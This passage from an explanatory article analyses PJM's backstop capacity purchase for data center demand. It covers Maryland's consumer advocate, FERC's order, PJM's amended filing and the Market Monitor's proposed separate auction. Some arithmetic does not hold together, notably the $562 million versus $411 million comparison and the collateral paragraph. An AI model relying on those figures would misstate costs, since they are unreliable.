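Maryland shows how uncertain the forecasts can be. None of the seven data center projects in the Maryland forecast had a formal agreement with a utility, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, wrote in August in *Maryland Office of People's Counsel Response to the Commission’s Request for Comments* (2026) that utilities had submitted their forecasts to help PJM buy capacity for a single year, but PJM was now using them to divide up 15 years of costs. The office also cited Amazon's decision to abandon a planned data center at Calvert Cliffs.

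The office estimated that Maryland customers could pay as much as $562 million over 15 years for the state's 135.4-megawatt share. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Inside Climate News that this was reasonable because bids could come close to PJM's price limit. But it is more than the price limit implies:

135.4 × $555 × 365 × 15 ≈ $411 million

The $562 million is the gross cost. If the auction price stayed at $325, the backstop charges would be about $171 million. The office is right that Maryland has little control over the bill, but the bill is likely to be well below the gross cost.

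### What a state can do

Maryland has gone further than most states in writing rules on who pays. Its Utility RELIEF Act, passed in 2026, declares that residential customers should not bear the financial risks of large loads, and that large loads that don't supply all their own electricity should pay for capacity purchases, including a backstop. The state utility commission still has to turn these principles into tariffs.

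The Maryland Office of People's Counsel wanted the commission to give the owner of each data center in the forecast a choice between signing a binding agreement to pay its share of the backstop for all 15 years and agreeing to cut demand at peak times. The utility would then use those cuts to opt out of the corresponding part of PJM's purchase.

The office also considered weaker options. A utility could hold the backstop charges in a separate account and bill data centers for them, with interest, when they open. That spares households the cost in the early years, but it fails if the data centers never open, which was the office's main concern.

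Maryland treats customers above 25 megawatts as large loads, while PJM's threshold is 50 megawatts. A 40-megawatt data center would therefore be subject to the state's tariff, but PJM would not count it as a large load.

Jon Gordon of the trade group Advanced Energy United warned that when one state protects its customers, the costs may move to another. The July plan limited this risk because, if an area opted out, PJM would have reduced both that area's share and its own total purchase. But if a load-serving entity stopped paying, PJM would have divided the unpaid amount among the others that owed backstop charges, including those in other states.

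### FERC's September 29 order

FERC ruled on the July plan 60 days after PJM filed it. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. It also opened a hearing, with arguments made in writing, on cost allocation, exit from PJM and collateral. A related proceeding would let FERC order changes itself, but FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a revised plan.

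The July terms help to explain why FERC singled out these three subjects.

PJM was dividing 15 years of costs using a forecast that was already starting to look too high, and it would charge everyone in an area if the utility there did nothing. Howland reported that FERC's concerns centered on how the plan allocated costs.

**Exit from PJM.** If a transmission owner (a company that owns high-voltage lines) left PJM while its customers still owed backstop charges, PJM would have required it to pay the rest of the obligation in advance. For the invented zone, with ten years left and a price of $500, the payment could be as much as $548 million. The rule would have protected the remaining customers from paying for capacity that PJM bought for someone else, but it would also have made leaving PJM very expensive.

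Load-serving entities would have had to post $1.5 million in collateral for every megawatt of their obligation. In the example, that is $450 million to secure a charge of $19.2 million a year. For the full 6,831 megawatts, it is more than $10 billion. If the auction price stayed at $325, 15 years of charges on one megawatt would total only $1.26 million, even at the $555 price limit. PJM needed some protection against defaults and a fall in the auction price, but the requirement was heavy for a small electricity supplier, and customers would probably have ended up paying for it.

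FERC did not send the 15-year term or the price limit to the hearing, although consumer advocates had criticized both. Silverman had correctly predicted in early September that FERC would approve the basic framework with only minor changes. Gordon had also correctly predicted that PJM would have no time for changes if it wanted to hold the auction in September.

The administration sided with FERC. On October 9, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to comply promptly and make large users pay for new generation. The department also wanted the purchase to be based on accurate, transparent information about demand.

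### The October 29 filing

PJM took FERC's suggestion and filed an amended plan. PJM Inside Lines describes the main changes:

| | July 31 filing | October 29 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load growth used to divide the cost | Forecast for summer 2028 minus forecast for summer 2026 | Forecast for 2028/2029 minus actual load at the summer 2026 peak |
| Source of the growth figures | PJM's 2026 load forecast | Firm growth reported by distribution utilities before bidding opens |
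| Collateral from load-serving entities | $1.5 million per megawatt | A lower uniform rate |
| Leaving PJM | The transmission owner pays the remaining obligation in advance | The load-serving entity stays responsible for its charges for the rest of the term |
| Bidding | September 30 to October 21, 2026 | March 1 to March 28, 2027 |
| Final target | Set during the bidding period | April 28, 2027 |
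| Results | By December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |

PJM had planned to open bidding on September 30. A five-month suspension counted from that date ends on the last day of February, so March 1 is the earliest practical date.

The new allocation method could make a big difference to a zone with many speculative projects. Suppose PJM's 2026 forecast showed a zone's large loads growing from 800 megawatts in summer 2026 to 1,400 in summer 2028. Under the July method, the zone's growth would be 600 megawatts. Suppose also that its large loads actually used only 600 megawatts in summer 2026, and that the utility now considers only 900 megawatts firm for 2028/2029. Under the October method, the zone's growth would be 300 megawatts.

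This is fairer than charging customers for projects that nobody expects anymore. But each zone's share depends on what utilities in the other zones report. If two utilities each expect 500 megawatts of growth in their zones and one reports only 250, its zone's share of the cost falls from half to a third, and the other zone's rises to two-thirds. PJM will need a consistent definition of "firm," or the most cautious utilities will push costs onto the rest.

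Utilities have reason to prefer the October plan, which the consultancy ICF thought reduced their risks, Howland reported. Lower collateral helps any utility that is also a load-serving entity, and utilities can now leave doubtful projects out of the calculation. The amended plan still relies on states to charge data centers instead of households, because PJM has gained no authority over retail bills since July.

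As of early December, there appears to be no FERC ruling on the amended filing and no public sign of a major new protest. If FERC takes 60 days again, it will rule around December 28.

### The consumer advocates' case

Maryland's advocate protested the July plan at FERC together with advocates from Delaware, the District of Columbia, Illinois and New Jersey. Their central objection was that data centers could avoid the cost of plants built for them, contrary to the White House pledge. The Maryland Office of People’s Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM ‘backstop’ procurement of generation* lists several more:

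- PJM had not shown that the region needed the purchase, given how uncertain the data center forecasts were.
- PJM wanted 15-year commitments, but it also accepted five-year private contracts as long enough to address the shortfall.
- PJM based its price limit on the cost of capacity for one year, although a 15-year guarantee makes a plant cheaper to finance.
- The plan had no protection against suppliers with enough market power to raise prices.

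The last objection is the most convincing. PJM limits some offers in its annual auction for this reason, but it would pay sellers what they ask in the central procurement, and only a limited number of projects can open in time.

The objection to the price limit is reasonable in principle, because a developer with guaranteed income should accept less per year. But even $555 would not cover a new gas plant's costs without energy revenue, so a much lower limit might leave PJM with few bids.

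PJM spokesman Jeffrey Shields replied that the region needs substantial new supply, that the governors and the White House had asked for 15-year terms, and that the plan leaves states room to assign the costs, Inside Climate News reported. All of this is true, but it doesn't help households in states that fail to assign the costs before the charges begin.

The advocates preferred a subscription. Utilities or suppliers that serve data centers would say how much capacity they wanted, and PJM would buy only that amount. Those subscribers would pay all the costs and provide all the collateral. According to Gordon, PJM considered this but concluded that it needed a mandatory purchase to deal with the immediate shortage. A subscription would also have been complicated to design, and PJM would have needed protection against subscribers that defaulted.

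The advocates also suggested speeding up PJM's plan to cut power first to data centers that don't bring new supply. FERC rejected that plan in October, which also made a subscription less practical. Data centers now get the same service whether or not they subscribe, so few would have a reason to volunteer.

### A separate auction for data centers

The Market Monitor's alternative deals with this problem by giving data centers less choice. PJM would take them out of the annual auction, and those without their own generation would bear the cost and risk of a separate auction. In the invented zone, A and B would pay for the new plants, just as they would if everything went well under PJM's plan. If B's owner canceled, other customers would not have to take over B's payments.

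The proposal would also lower the price everyone else pays in the annual auction. Under PJM's backstop, data centers pay only the extra cost of the new plants, while their forecast demand still helps set the annual price for every household. The effect on the annual price is probably much larger than the backstop charges. The Monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers, while the backstop charges on a full 6,831-megawatt purchase at the price limit would be about $573 million a year if the auction price stayed at $325. This is why the Monitor and the advocates were concerned about the December auction, which they said could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars, as Howland reported.

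PJM would have to take all data centers, including those already running, out of the annual auction to achieve the full saving. Removing only the new ones would save less, though they accounted for most of the Monitor's estimate in the December 2025 auction.

In its letter refusing to delay the December auction, PJM replied mainly that it might buy too little capacity if it left data centers out. A separate auction could address this concern if PJM held it soon and required data centers to take part. But a data center planned for 2028 can't get a new gas plant by then, however much it pays. If it opens anyway, it will rely on the same reserves as everyone else, and the separate auction will change who pays but won't make the grid more reliable in 2028.

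The legal obstacles may be just as hard to overcome. PJM still couldn't bill data centers directly, so a separate auction would depend on states or contracts to pass the cost on to them, as the backstop does. The Monitor would also need to persuade FERC that a separate auction doesn't discriminate unfairly against new data centers.

Utilities object to PJM's purchase for their own reasons. FirstEnergy prefers direct contracts that don't involve PJM, which is close to what the Monitor wants for data centers that can find a supplier. When a data center can't find one, someone still has to collect the money, and utilities would rather not do it.

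### Can a private contract raise other customers' bills?

One argument against private contracts is that data center companies will sign up the best new plants, leaving fewer for the annual auction and raising the price for everyone else. This would be true if the contract removed a plant and left demand unchanged. But the contract also covers a data center's demand, so the effect depends on what would have happened without it:

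| Without the contract, would the plant open? | Without the contract, would the data center open? | Effect of the contract on other customers' auction price |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Lowers it |
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | No | Little or none, if the plant covers the data center's full requirement |
| Yes | No | Raises it |

The argument holds in the last row. Suppose a developer was already going to build a 300-megawatt plant and sell its capacity in the auction, which would have eased the shortage for everyone. A data center company then offers the developer a long contract and builds a data center in the region that it would otherwise have built in Texas. The region has the same supply it would have had without the contract, but more demand.

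The first row is the outcome PJM hopes for, and it may be common while developers lack buyers. But turbines are scarce, and the data center company's plant might use one that another developer would have installed elsewhere in PJM. In that case, the contract doesn't raise the price, but the region gains nothing from it, so it belongs in the second row.

Whether the plant is cheap matters less than one might expect. Every seller in the annual auction gets the same price, so the owner of a cheap plant keeps the benefit. For example, if an auction clears at $325, removing 300 megawatts of supply offered at $200 and the same amount of demand leaves the price at $325.

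This reasoning doesn't work for PJM's central procurement, where PJM pays each seller its own price. Suppose PJM wants 600 megawatts for 2031/2032 and has two suitable offers, 300 megawatts at $400 and 300 at $500. It buys both at an average of $450. If a data center company first signs a private contract for the cheaper plant and PJM reduces its target by 300 megawatts, PJM buys only the $500 plant. PJM spends less in total, but the customers responsible for the remaining 300 megawatts now pay $500 instead of $450, or about $5.5 million more a year. If PJM would otherwise have spread the cost of all 600 megawatts over every customer, though, the contract saves those customers money, because the data center company pays for half of the 600 megawatts.

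A data center that opens years before its plant can also leave other customers worse off until the plant is running. This would happen without the contract too, unless the contract persuaded the company to build the data center. While the auction price is at its cap, the extra demand can't raise the price, so it reduces everyone's reserves instead.

A contract for an existing plant adds no supply, so the annual price can rise as much as it would without the contract. Google has agreed to buy the output of Constellation's existing plants. If it uses that output to supply new data centers, the price could rise in this way, unless Google's payments keep open a reactor that would otherwise have closed.

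Even a contract for a new plant doesn't cover the cost of new power lines. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel has filed a challenge at FERC to how PJM divides the cost of regional transmission projects driven by data center growth. It also wants Maryland to require data centers either to stay on the system long enough to pay for the local lines built for them or to pay an exit fee.
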